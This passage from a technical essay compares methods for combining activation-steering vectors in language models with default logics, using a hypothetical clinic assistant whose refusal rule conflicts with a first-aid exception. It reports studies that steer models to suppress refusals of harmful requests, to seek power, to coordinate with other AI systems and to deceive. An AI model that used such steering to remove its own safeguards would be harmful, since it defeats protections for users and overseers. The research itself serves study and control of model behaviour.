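Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had more success with plain addition. They tested four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters with three kinds of vector: one changed the language of the answer, one suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and one made answers concise. They scaled each vector to length 1 and added it at the layer where it worked best. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4, and the other two at layer 14 with strength 6.

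Their score is the harmonic mean of the success on each attribute and the relevance of the answer, so it is low if any of them is low. Steering for language and suppressed refusal together scored higher on average than a prompt asking for both, on all four models. Steering for language and conciseness together generally scored lower than the prompt and varied more from one language to another. Kang and his co-authors conjecture that vectors combine more successfully when they are perpendicular. The language and refusal vectors were nearly perpendicular, whereas the language and conciseness vectors had a slight positive cosine at later layers.

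The conciseness result may have other explanations. Models readily follow a prompt such as "answer in German and keep it short", but often refuse one that asks them to drop their restrictions, so prompting is harder to beat for conciseness. The conciseness score also counts tokens, and some languages need more tokens than others to express the same thing. Finally, the vectors act at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, eight layers process the language shift before the conciseness vector acts, so a cosine measured at a single layer only partly describes how the two vectors interact.

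### Why the two studies differ

Kang and colleagues put their vectors on layers much further apart than Subbiah and her co-authors did, who tried only layers 16 and 20 and sometimes had to put two vectors on neighbouring layers. Subbiah's group chose strengths that maximised trait expression while keeping coherence above a threshold, whereas Kang's group chose them by a score that included relevance throughout.

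Normalisation may matter too. Both studies tried vectors of length 1. Subbiah and her co-authors then gave every trait the same strength, although some traits need more strength than others, while Kang and his co-authors chose a strength for each attribute.

The studies also differ in the traits they tested and the comparisons they made. Language and refusal affect fairly separate aspects of an answer, while rhyme, slang and sentence length all affect the wording and so interfere with one another. One study compared a pair of vectors with a prompt, and the other compared a pair with each vector alone, so a pair can succeed by the first standard and fail by the second. Because the studies differ in all these respects at once, comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most.

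For the clinic, strengths tuned for R2 and R4 separately may not work when both fire. A high-scoring answer may also be too thin to be useful, for example to a child with a burned hand. Kang and his co-authors list as a success a one-line German reply to a question about how vaccination and herd immunity work. The whole reply is that vaccines protect against infection and that without infection there is no illness or pain.

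### Calculating the overlap

Suppose u₁ and u₂ are steering vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them. If we add α₁u₁ + α₂u₂, the activation moves along u₁ by

α₁ + α₂ cos θ

and along u₂ by α₂ + α₁ cos θ. The second term in each expression is the interference. The table uses a strength of 4 for both vectors, with cosines that researchers measured for three pairs of traits.

| Pair | Cosine | Push along the first if we raise both | Push along the first if we raise it and lower the second |
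|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular vectors | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 5.84 | 2.16 |
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Power and coordination | 0.87 | 7.48 | 0.52 |
| Exact opposites | −1 | 0 | 8 |

The cosines for the tones come from Ghasemi and colleagues. The figure for power and coordination comes from *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). "Power" means seeking power, and "coordination" means cooperating with other AI systems. Raising one of these traits while lowering the other at equal strength cancels 87% of the push.

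The formula also casts doubt on cancellation as an explanation of the conciseness result. A positive cosine between the language and conciseness vectors would strengthen both pushes, so they can't have cancelled at that layer. Their combined push might have been too strong instead.

We can compensate for a known cosine by giving each vector the strength p/(1 + cos θ), which moves the activation by p along both. For the concise and expert vectors with p = 4, each strength is 7.3 and the activation moves by 7.6 in total, compared with 5.7 for perpendicular vectors. At a cosine of −0.9, each strength would have to be 40. At −1, no strengths work, because any movement along one vector is movement away from the other.

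### Learning a gate for each trait

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced a method called MAT-Steer that learns both the vectors and their gates from examples. For each token it computes

h' = h + G₁(h)θ₁ + … + G_T(h)θ_T

where T is the number of traits, θₜ is the vector for trait t, and the gate Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜh + bₜ) lies between 0 and 1. The function σ squeezes any number into that range, and training sets wₜ and bₜ. The method then rescales h' to the length of h.

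Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

| Term | What it adds up | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | For each trait, the squared distance between the distribution of good activations and that of bad activations after steering | Make steered activations resemble good ones |
| Preservation | Gₜ(h)² over activations that already show the trait | Leave good activations alone |
| Sparsity | Gₜ(h) over activations that lack the trait | Open few gates at once |
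| Orthogonality | The squared cosine between each pair of vectors | Reduce overlap |

The alignment term compares whole distributions, so it can correct a difference in spread as well as in the average. It doesn't need a good and a bad response to the same prompt.

On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test, and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a social bias test. The best competing steering method for each test reached 58.6%, 54.7% and 58.1%. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the truthfulness test with parts of the method removed. Accuracy dropped to 57.4% without the preservation term and to 58.1% without the sparsity term, both of which discourage unnecessary edits. It dropped less, to 59.7%, without the orthogonality term, which keeps the vectors apart.

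The gates were fairly selective. On 100 toxic texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates averaged 0.14. On 100 neutral texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08 and the others 0.12.

Other researchers got weaker results from MAT-Steer. When Ghasemi and her co-authors used it on Llama-3.1-8B to induce personality traits such as humour and deception, it scored 1.51 out of 10 for two traits and 1.78 for three, barely above the unsteered scores of 1.42 and 1.71. Ogasawara and co-authors couldn't fully reproduce the original set-up. Their unsteered model was instruction-tuned and already scored 89% on the toxicity test, so the gains aren't directly comparable with those Nguyen and his co-authors reported.

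Each gate reads the activation but not the other gates, so R2 can't close R1's gate directly. R1's gate could still learn the exception if the training data treated answering first-aid questions as correct behaviour for R1. The preservation term would then push the gate towards 0 on those questions. A positive weight on "medical" and a negative one on "first aid" could produce this, much like in R1's neuron in the CILP translation. Nguyen and his co-authors didn't train gates on rules with exceptions, so it is unknown whether this would work reliably.

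The orthogonality term could interfere when two rules have opposite effects. It gives two vectors with a cosine of −1 the same maximum penalty as two identical vectors. If R1 adds refusal and R2 removes it, training would therefore tend to turn R2's vector away from the direction that removes refusal.

### Setting positions instead of adding vectors

Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. Ogasawara and co-authors instead choose a target position t along a vector u of length 1 and move the activation to it:

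h' = h + (t − u·h)u

where u·h is the activation's current position along u. Applying this step twice has the same effect as applying it once.

When two steering vectors overlap, the order matters because setting the position along the second vector also shifts the position along the first. Ogasawara and colleagues measured this on Llama 2 7B Chat with multiple-choice questions about power and coordination. They varied the target for coordination and recorded the spread in the score for power. The spread was 2.17 with plain addition, 1.49 when they set power first, and 0.14 when they set it last.

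To remove the dependence on order, they describe the activation by new coordinates. They write the part that lies in the space spanned by the steering vectors as

z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …

and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Changing z₁ then leaves z₂ as it was, so the order of the steps makes no difference. The spread for power became 1.11 in either order. It didn't reach zero, since later layers can still mix two coordinates that the method sets independently.

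The method also widened the range over which one trait could vary while the other stayed fixed. Across ten combinations of highly correlated traits, the range averaged 3.22 when the second trait was at its low setting, compared with 1.55 for plain addition.

Warmth and sycophancy were harder to separate. The unsteered model chose the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and the warm one 61.5% of the time. When Ogasawara and co-authors lowered sycophancy alone, warmth fell to 26.5%. When they also raised warmth, warmth reached 30% with plain addition and 43% with the new coordinates, with sycophancy at 51.5% in both cases. The training examples contained hardly any activations that were warm without being sycophantic, so the vectors may not have captured the difference well.

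Order dependence could be useful for exceptions, although it is a fault when we want both traits. If R1 sets the refusal position to "refuse" and R2 then sets the same position to "answer", R2 replaces R1's setting however strong it was. The clinic would apply its rules from general to specific, without needing strengths that double with each rule. Using separate coordinates for "refuse" and "answer" would remove this advantage.

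### One rotation for all the traits

ORBIT, the method by Ghasemi and her co-authors, changes an activation's direction without changing its length. It needs no training beyond extracting the vectors. For each token it works as follows:

1. Build one space that contains all the trait vectors, together with a second direction for each trait that captures further variation between the examples.
2. Measure the activation's position sₖ along each trait vector bₖ, and set the gate to gₖ = max(0, −sₖ). The gate is closed if the activation already leans towards the trait, and otherwise opens in proportion to how far it leans away.
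3. Add up the vectors gₖbₖ to get a target direction. If all gates are closed, leave the activation alone.
4. Rotate the part of the activation inside the shared space until it points in the target direction, and keep the rest.

An optional last step adds a small push towards each trait whose gate is open. Because the rotation preserves length, Ghasemi and her co-authors can apply it throughout the network, while additive methods usually act at only a few layers to limit the damage.

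They compared ORBIT with plain addition and with K-Steering, which Narmeen Oozeer and co-workers introduced in 2025. K-Steering trains a small neural network to recognise all the traits from an activation, then moves the activation in the direction that most increases the scores of the desired traits. The table shows the average trait scores on Llama-3.2-3B, on a scale from 0 to 10. The tones are ways of speaking, such as cautious or casual.

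| Traits steered | Unsteered | Plain addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| Two personality traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| Three personality traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |

ORBIT's advantage is large for personality traits and small for tones. On both larger models, plain addition scored slightly higher than ORBIT for three tones. K-Steering hardly changed the output, but Ghasemi and her co-authors allowed it only one step per token, and more steps might have worked better.

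Averaging across traits can obscure a decline in one of them. With three tones steered at once on Llama-3.2-3B, the least improved tone's score fell by 0.99 points on average under both ORBIT and plain addition.

ORBIT also slightly raised both conciseness (from 5.75 to 6.38) and expertise (from 7.50 to 7.69), even though their vectors have a negative cosine similarity. In a separate test, the researchers raised "casual" from 1.50 to 8.19 while lowering "expert" from 7.31 to 1.41. They decided in advance which tone to raise and which to lower, so the method didn't have to resolve a conflict.

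### Opposed pushes lie on one line

None of these ways of separating vectors can resolve the conflict between R1 and R2, because one rule increases the behaviour that the other decreases. If R1 adds 4r and R2 adds −4r, where r is the refusal direction, both vectors lie on the same line, so R2 has no separate direction in which to take effect without disturbing R1.

The orthogonalised method that Subbiah and her co-authors tested removes the second vector's component along the first. If R1 comes first, this removes all of R2, and the assistant refuses the question about the burned hand. Listing R2 first removes all of R1 instead. The order in which an engineer happens to list the vectors therefore determines which rule takes priority, without anyone having chosen it.

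A separately built "answer" vector a doesn't avoid the problem. If a has length 1 and a cosine of −0.8 with the refusal direction r, removing its component along r leaves a vector of length 0.6 perpendicular to r. This new vector may change the style or content of the reply, but it no longer counteracts R1's push of 4 along r.

The coordinates that Ogasawara and co-authors use require that no vector be a combination of the others, which excludes exact opposites but allows r and a. We could set both coordinates to 4, and both settings would hold exactly. But the part of the activation along these vectors would be 4r + 4a, which reaches only 0.8 along each. Adding the vectors would give the same compromise.

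When two traits are exact opposites, ORBIT's gates select whichever one the activation lacks. ORBIT then turns an activation that leans towards refusal towards answering, and vice versa. Since it acts repeatedly as the activation passes through the network, it could reverse its own earlier edits. Its gates respond to what the model is about to do and contain no information about which rule is the exception.

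The engineer therefore has to settle R1 against R2 before combining the vectors, by closing a gate or choosing which push to apply.

### Choosing dimensions, signs and moments

Some methods restrict an edit instead of changing the vector's direction. GAPS, the method by Fereidouni and colleagues, uses two tests to select which numbers in an activation to steer. The first is done in advance and keeps only the positions in the activation whose values reliably distinguish the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one. The second is repeated for every token and allows steering at one of those positions only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour.

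Fereidouni and co-authors combined these tests with DSAS, whose gate scales the whole vector. Without steering, Gemma-3 4B produced toxic text 6.52% of the time. Under the same limits on lost capability, DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS reduced it to 0.48%. Each experiment steered only one behaviour, so the results don't show how two rules interact. Smaller edits would probably reduce interference between R2 and R4. But the second test would let R1 move the numbers that look like answering and R2 move those that look like refusing, which would push the activation towards a mixture.

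K-CAST uses one steering vector and sets its sign according to a condition, which avoids adding opposed pushes together. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, applied it to short logical arguments that models tend to judge by whether the content is believable. Adding the vector with one sign made models more accurate on valid arguments, and the opposite sign improved accuracy on invalid ones. Applying the same push to every argument never improved Llama 3.2 3B's overall accuracy.

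K-CAST stores the activations of labelled arguments, finds the stored activations nearest to a new one, and steers the new activation in the direction that suits most of them. It raised accuracy on Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8% to 92.6%. A simpler version, which compared the activation with one average vector for valid arguments and one for invalid ones, reached 81.0%. On Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy stayed at 85.3% with K-CAST, but the model became somewhat less dependent on whether the content was believable.

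This is a more promising design for R1 and R2 than adding two vectors. A selector could apply +4r to an ordinary medical question and −4r to a first-aid question, and it would never apply both. But the experiment is easier than handling an exception, because every argument is either valid or invalid and the two conditions never hold together, whereas every question that triggers R2 also triggers R1. The condition that K-CAST detects is also the correct answer, so part of the gain may come from passing the detector's output to the model. In the clinic, someone still has to specify that first aid takes precedence.

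Two actions can also take turns. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests and then offer a safe alternative. They built a refusal vector and an "alternative" vector, which they obtained by contrasting refusals that explain themselves with bare refusals. They removed the alternative vector's overlap with refusal and gave the two vectors strengths that change with each new token i:

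refusal strength = a(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b(1 + √(i/T))

Here a and b are the starting strengths and T is the maximum length of the reply. A quarter of the way to that limit, the refusal strength has halved and the alternative strength has grown by half. At the limit, the refusal strength is zero and the alternative strength has doubled. A short reply covers only the beginning of this schedule, so changing the maximum length also changes the balance between the two.

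The method steers only if the activation, averaged over all layers, already points somewhat towards refusal. It therefore wouldn't enforce R1 on a medical question that the model is inclined to answer.

Applying the vectors in turn works for actions that belong in the same reply, such as refusing to give a dose and then providing the clinic's phone number. It doesn't work for R1 and R2, because the clinic wanted R2 to remove the refusal altogether. A reply that first refuses to help with a burned hand and then explains how to cool it would follow both rules only in part.

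### Scores that penalise a correct override

The measures in these studies mostly reward outputs that meet several aims at once. Kang and his co-authors' harmonic mean requires every attribute to appear, and Kwon and colleagues count replies that both refuse and offer an alternative. Even Nguyen and his co-authors' example of a conflict, between being helpful and being unbiased, has a solution that satisfies both aims. A model asked how immigration has harmed the job market can give an informative answer without accepting that it has.

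Such measures would rank replies about the burned hand wrongly. Suppose we score refusal and answering from 0 to 1 and take the harmonic mean. A reply that answers fully and doesn't refuse gets 1 for answering and 0 for refusing, so its harmonic mean is 0, while a muddled reply that gets 0.5 for each has a harmonic mean of 0.5. Tuning the vectors to raise this score would therefore push the assistant toward half-refusing.

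K-CAST comes closer to the clinic's problem because each input has one correct side. Lee and colleagues' combined refusal rules also come closer, and removing refusal from some categories weakened it in others. Neither experiment isolates the case where a general rule and a narrower exception both fire on the same input.

To test R1 and R2, the clinic could collect first-aid questions and compare the replies when both rules are active with the replies when only R2 is. If R2 overrides R1 completely, R1 should make no difference to these replies. The clinic would also need medical questions that don't ask for first aid, to check that the assistant still refuses them when both rules are active. Otherwise, a vector that stopped all refusals would pass the test.

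## Which failures of the logics recur in steering

A failure recurs in steering if a steered model goes wrong for the same reason a logic did, even if the symptom differs. Few steering experiments have isolated cases where a general rule and its exception fire together, so most of the conclusions below are inferred at least partly from arithmetic or code.

| Failure in the logics | Counterpart in steering | Verdict | Basis |
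|---|---|---|---|
| Rival extensions | A blend that no extension contains | Recurs in another form | Inference |
| Missing specificity | A general rule and its exception count equally in a sum | Recurs | Inference from arithmetic and published code |
| Fixed priorities | Fixed strengths | Recurs | Experiments on uneven effects; inference for exceptions |
| Exceptions in a circle | Gates at half strength | Recurs in another form | Derivation |
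| Drowning | Closing a gate removes a vector's useful side effects | Recurs in another form | Experiments on side effects; inference for their loss |
| Yale shooting problem | An optimiser makes a rule's condition false | Recurs in another form | Experiment on training; inference for steering |
| Preemption disputes | The designer's choice of gate formula | Recurs | Inference |
| Complexity | The cost of auditing a rule set | Does not recur at run time | Inference |

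### Blends and missing specificity

A sum of the vectors for R4 and R5 can produce an answer of medium length, which neither extension contains. Letting the two gates block each other doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose each gate opens as far as the other is closed:

g₄ = 1 − g₅

g₅ = 1 − g₄

If g₄ and g₅ can only be 0 or 1, these equations have two solutions, which match the two extensions. But *Equilibrium States in Numerical Argumentation Networks* (2014), which applies such equations to arguments that attack each other, notes that any two values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 are also a solution. For example, both equations hold when g₄ is 0.7 and g₅ is 0.3, and the model then gets most of the push towards "short" and some of the push towards "long".

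Some methods set a required range instead of adding a fixed push. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from the activations, and computes the smallest edit that brings the probe's score into an allowed range. It controls one attribute at a time. If an engineer used the same probe for R1 and R2, R1 might require a refusal score of at least 0.9 and R2 a score of at most 0.1. No activation can meet both requirements at one layer, so the calculation has no solution and the conflict becomes visible. If the rules act at different layers, each requirement can be met in turn, and the later layer's rule prevails only because of its position.

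Specificity is missing because the sum includes only vectors and their strengths, and neither encodes that first-aid questions are a kind of medical question. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives vectors from changes to a model's weights and reports more accurate control of combined behaviours than existing steering methods. This could help R2 and R4 work together, but it doesn't encode that R2 should cancel R1.

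### Strengths as fixed priorities

The failure that Dung and Son found in fixed priorities recurs in steering. An engineer who gives R2 a strength of 6 and R1 a strength of 4 ranks the two rules for every input on which both fire, including the first-aid exam question about the adrenaline dose, where the reason for the ranking doesn't apply.

Strengths are also less dependable than a ranking, because steering with the same strength affects some inputs much more than others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models trivia questions, let them answer "I don't know", and sampled each model's answer several times. When no sample was correct, they called an error confident if the model gave the same wrong answer in most samples, and uncertain if it rarely repeated that answer. Then they steered the models towards "unknown". The table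 shows the rise in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The random direction had the same side effect on neutral text as the steering vector. It also shifted some uncertain answers, so part of the steering vector's effect on answers comes from how easily uncertain ones change. If refusal behaves similarly, R2 will override R1 when the model is about equally likely to answer or refuse, and may fail when refusal is much more likely.

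Effects also vary between tasks. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions, then used them for emails and summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly, while the tweet style became much stronger. A clinic that tunes R4 to outweigh R5 on short test questions could therefore find R5 outweighing R4 in long messages. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues showing that a vector that works on some inputs may have the opposite effect on others. If that happened to R2's vector, raising its strength would produce more refusals.

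A prioritised logic at least applies its ranking every time, even where the ranking is unjustified. Fixed strengths can fail in both ways.

### A circle of gates

The clinic's three message rules have no extension, because each one blocks another in a circle. We can derive what happens if an engineer turns them into gates. The derivation is our own and doesn't rest on a steering experiment. Let A be the rule that adds a warning, B the rule that adds a phone number and C the rule that adds a link. Each gate should open as far as the gate of the rule that blocks it is closed:

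gA = 1 − gB

gB = 1 − gC

gC = 1 − gA

If the gates can only be 0 or 1, going once around the circle turns gA = 1 into gA = 0, and gA = 0 into gA = 1, so there is no solution.

If the software updates all three gates at once, starting with all of them off, they alternate between all on and all off, as they would in one of Leitgeb's nets. If they instead start with some on and some off, they cycle through all six such combinations.

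Now let the gates take any value between 0 and 1. Substituting the equations into one another gives

gA = 1 − (1 − (1 − gA)) = 1 − gA

so gA = 1/2, and the other two gates are also 1/2. This is the only solution. Updating all the gates together still doesn't reach it, because a gate at 0.6 makes the next one 0.4 and the values keep swinging around one half. They do settle if each gate moves only halfway to its new value at every step.

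Gabbay (2012), in *The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics*, found the same solution for three arguments that attack one another in a circle. He also reports a theorem that continuous equations of this kind always have at least one solution between 0 and 1, so graded gates remove the visible sign of a contradiction. Gabbay reads any value strictly between 0 and 1 as "undecided", but steering software multiplies a vector by that value. If each rule has a strength of 4, the model gets 2 units each of "warning", "phone number" and "link".

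The effect of steering at half strength depends on the behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) steered a small Gemma model to stop putting code-block marks around JSON, a common data format. The marks always appeared below a strength of 2.5 and never appeared above 3.5, so halving a strength of 3.5 would have left them in place. Other behaviours may respond more gradually, so the clinic's message could contain all three items, none of them, or a different selection each time.

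The half-open gates can also affect other rules. Suppose a fourth rule adds a closing sentence if the message contains none of the three items. Its gate opens to 1/8 if we multiply the three values of 1 − g, and to 1/2 if we subtract the largest g from 1. The difference comes entirely from the formula, although both numbers look like degrees of evidence.

A language model makes only one pass through its layers per token, so the software may have no chance to repeat the calculation. If it computes gA first and treats the other gates as closed, it gets 1 for gA, then 0 for gC and 1 for gB. The message gets both a warning and a phone number, which breaks the first rule. Starting with another gate would break a different rule.

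### Drowning inside a vector

Under rational closure, a first-aid answer omitted the phone number because the question was exceptional in another respect. Giving the phone-number rule its own vector and gate avoids this particular problem, because closing R1's gate then doesn't affect that rule.

The loss can still occur within a single vector. Lee and colleagues made their refusal vector by contrasting openings such as "Sorry I can't" with ones such as "Sure! Let me", so it may carry an apologetic tone as well as a refusal. If the clinic made its own vector from old refusals, most of which ended with the phone number, that vector might also push the model to give the number. Suppose the clinic's vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with a direction that produces the number. At strength 4, R1 then adds 1.2 units along that direction. When R2 closes R1's gate, it removes all 1.2 units,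 although nobody wanted first-aid answers to omit the number. Cancelling R1 with −4r has the same result.

Researchers have measured similar side effects. Luo and colleagues found that steering the queries, which attention uses to select tokens, changes which parts of the input a model attends to, and that this change accounts for some of the loss in general ability. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) chooses the least damaging edit within a set angle of the steering vector. Both papers treat side effects as harm to be reduced, but drowning concerns one that people have come to rely on. So far, the only evidence that closing a gate would remove that side effect is arithmetic.

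### The shooting problem and small edits

In the Yale shooting problem, circumscription can avoid an exception at the shooting by accepting an earlier one, in which the gun becomes unloaded. A steering method could make a similar substitution if it searched for the smallest total edit that makes a rule hold.

Suppose R1 requires the "refuse" reading at layer 20 to be at least 4 whenever the "medical" reading at layer 10 exceeds 0.5. A question about vaccines scores 0.6 for "medical" and 0 for "refuse". Raising the "refuse" reading enough to satisfy R1 takes an edit of about 4 units. Lowering the "medical" reading by 0.1 also satisfies R1, because the rule then no longer applies. A method that minimises the total edit will lower the "medical" reading, and the assistant will answer the question instead of refusing.

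Circumscription at least produced two accounts of what happened, which showed that something was wrong. Edits have numerical sizes that are seldom equal, so the method returns only the smaller edit, and the engineer may never learn that there was another.

This suggests that the problem threatens methods that minimise intervention and no others. The published methods don't bear that out:

- Cheng and Amo Alonso first state the problem for the whole network, minimising the sum of the squared edits at all layers. Solving it would be slow and might not yield the best answer, so they find the smallest edit at each layer separately.
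- Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, add a vector only if a probe's score misses its target, and then only as much as the target requires.
- *FishBack* (2026) fixes the size of the change in a concept and minimises the resulting movement in the model's predictions.
- Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, plan edits across all layers, with penalties for missing a target and for editing too much.

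Each method aims at an unconditional target, such as a low toxicity score. The problem it solves contains no if-then rule, so the method can't succeed by making a rule's condition false. Working from the first layer to the last also protects against this, because the edit at layer 10 is final before the method reaches layer 20. Skifstad and colleagues compute their settings from the last layer backwards, but their penalties contain no conditions either.

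The danger arises when an engineer writes the whole rule into the quantity to be optimised and lets the method change what the condition reads. That quantity need not be the size of an intervention. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trained networks to obey if-then rules and scored the truth of "if A then B" as

1 − x + xy

where x is the network's confidence in A and y its confidence in B. With x = 0.6 and y = 0.1, the score is 0.46. Raising y by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the score, but lowering x by 0.1 adds 0.09, so training gains more by denying A.

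In one experiment, a network learned the shapes of coloured objects from labels and also had to obey the rule "if it is blue, it is a circle". It predicted colours correctly at first, but after training it no longer classified anything as blue. Most of the examples were neither blue nor circular, but each slightly reduced the network's tendency to predict "blue", and their combined effect outweighed that of the relevant examples. Giving such examples less weight reduced the bias.

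This experiment shows that an optimiser can satisfy a rule by making its condition false, even when it isn't minimising an intervention. It doesn't show that a steering method would do the same, because the experiment changed the network's weights, not its activations. Ordinary gated steering avoids this failure because it optimises nothing while the model runs.

### Choices and costs that remain

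The dispute over Clyde and George comes up again when an engineer writes the formula for R1's gate. The formula g₁(1 − g₂) does not depend on why g₁ is open, so for a burn at work R2 closes R1 whichever route led to "medical". The formula therefore implements Sandewall's off-path preemption, which the engineer may have adopted without noticing.

The clinic has to make a similar choice about undecided conflicts. Closing the gates of both R4 and R5 blocks the ambiguity, while leaving both at one half spreads it to every gate that depends on them. An experiment can show how a model behaves under each formula, but it can't determine which behaviour the clinic should choose.

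Default reasoning is complex because it requires searching for a set of conclusions that fits all the rules. A steered network doesn't do this search, so its rules add little computation. With 40 rules at one layer and activations of 4,096 numbers, computing the gates and scaling the vectors takes about 330,000 multiplications per token, while a model with eight billion parameters already needs roughly eight billion.

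Whoever maintains the rules now has to find the conflicts. A program can check all 780 pairs of rules for exception closure, but testing the model takes longer. Ten test questions for each pair would produce 7,800 replies to grade, and they could still miss problems that appear only when one of the 9,880 possible sets of three rules fires together.

### Noisy conditions and misleading readings

The logics take "this is a medical question" as a fact, but a gate has to estimate whether it is true. If three gates are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right for only 86% of questions like the one about the burned dog.

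Better data may not fix this. Lee and colleagues found that their method soon stopped improving as they added examples. They chose thresholds that balance missed refusals against false refusals, but the clinic may consider refusing a first-aid question much worse than answering an ordinary medical one.

To measure what a gate contributes, Sadeghi and Becker repeated their experiment but steered the model only on questions that a probe flagged as ones the model couldn't answer. They had decided in advance that the gate should keep at least 80% of the benefit on uncertain errors and at most half of the harm to correct answers.

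| Model | Benefit kept | Correct answers lost, without → with gate | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65% | 7 → 2 points | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84% | 3 → 0.8 points | Yes |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95% | 0.8 → 0.6 points | No |

The Gemma result depends on four lost answers instead of five, so it is weak evidence about harm. A simpler gate, based on the model's uncertainty about its first word, passed only in LLaMA, so a gate that works in one model may not work in another.

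Detecting a condition perfectly may not provide a way to steer the model's response to it. Galeone and colleagues asked a model about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia. A classifier separated these questions from real ones without error from layer 5 onwards. But when they added the average difference between the two groups to the activations, the model made up more answers. The directions that detected invented places were nearly perpendicular to the one that produced refusals, with cosines of 0.12 and −0.06.

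Sadeghi and Becker found a milder version of the same gap for truthfulness. The direction that best detected true answers shifted the model towards them only 21% to 64% as much as a plain difference of averages did, when both had the same side effect on neutral text. Directions closer to the difference of averages steered better in 59 of 60 combinations across layers, models and two concepts. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests that this happens because probes pick up patterns that predict a concept but have little influence on later layers. Restricting probes to influential directions lowered their median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but made them much better for steering. *Representation Without Control* (2026) adds that a readable pattern may have no causal connection to the output.

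A method such as Cheng and Amo Alonso's can guarantee that the refusal reading is in the right range, but the assistant may still answer. They acknowledge that a guarantee about the text would need much stronger assumptions. Default logic has no such gap, since a reasoner who derives "refuse" has concluded it.

### Vector length and edited activations

Unlike a rank, a strength has an effect that depends on the length of the rule's vector. Suppose R1's vector is 2.8 times as long as R2's, a ratio that Ghasemi and colleagues found between trait vectors, and points in exactly the opposite direction. Giving both rules a strength of 4 then leaves a net push towards refusal of 7.2 times the length of R2's vector, so R1 easily overrides R2 even though the settings file shows them as equal.

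The length often comes from the data. The experiments in *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately kept each vector at the length that the averages produced. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this source of dominance, but a given strength still means different things in different places. Subbiah and colleagues used strengths of 30 and 58 at two layers of Qwen, and only 4 and 8 at the same layers of Llama. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) recommends comparing methods by the relative size of the change,

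ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where the bars denote the length of a vector. An engineer who moves R2 to another layer and keeps its strength may change ρ a great deal and so reverse which rule prevails. Equal values of ρ don't guarantee equal influence either, because some behaviours change more readily than others.

Rules can also disturb each other's conditions, as the code of Conditional Activation Steering allows. Skifstad and colleagues criticise most steering methods for ignoring how an edit spreads through later layers. They approximate each layer k by a matrix Aₖ that converts a small change in its input into the resulting change in its output. If R1 adds u to the activation entering layer 10, the activation entering layer 12 changes by about A₁₁A₁₀u. A condition that reads direction c at that point shifts by

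c · (A₁₁A₁₀u)

Suppose R2's gate opens only when the "first aid" reading is at least 5, and the burned-hand question would score 5.5. If R1's edit lowers the reading by 0.8, to 4.7, R2's gate stays closed.

The order of rules also matters in default logic, but there a rule can block another only through its conclusion. In a network, any overlap between an edit and a later rule's condition is enough to interfere with that rule. An engineer could use the matrix calculation to anticipate large shifts, but it is an estimate, and in Gemma 2 2B the matrices were less similar across prompts in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

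### Is steering inference at all?

An engineer could reject the whole comparison with logic, because a logic determines what follows from some rules, whereas steering adjusts a machine. *RealControlBench* (2026) likewise describes steering as an attempt to reach a desired region of behaviour without making the model less useful. It separates the direction of a push from its dosage, because either can be wrong while the other is right. On this view, a blend or a half-open gate is a setting, not a contradiction. If the result is off target, the engineer should measure the error and correct it.

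The results of Skifstad and colleagues make this a serious objection, because their method works without a theory of exceptions. At every layer, it measures how far the activation is from a target and corrects it in proportion. It cut toxic continuations by Llama-3-8B from 5.14% to 0.12% and barely changed the model's score on a broad knowledge test. It can also steer several concepts at once by tracking a separate error for each.

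The objection is right about the mechanism, and this is why the logics' theorems about complexity and the existence of extensions don't transfer. But a controller needs a target, and the targets come from the clinic's rules. Suppose R1 sets a refusal target of +4 and R2 a target of −4 on the same scale, and both correct their errors with the same gain K. At position x, the total correction is

K(4 − x) + K(−4 − x) = −2Kx

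which is zero only at x = 0, halfway between the targets. Improving the controller holds the assistant more firmly at a point that neither rule asked for.

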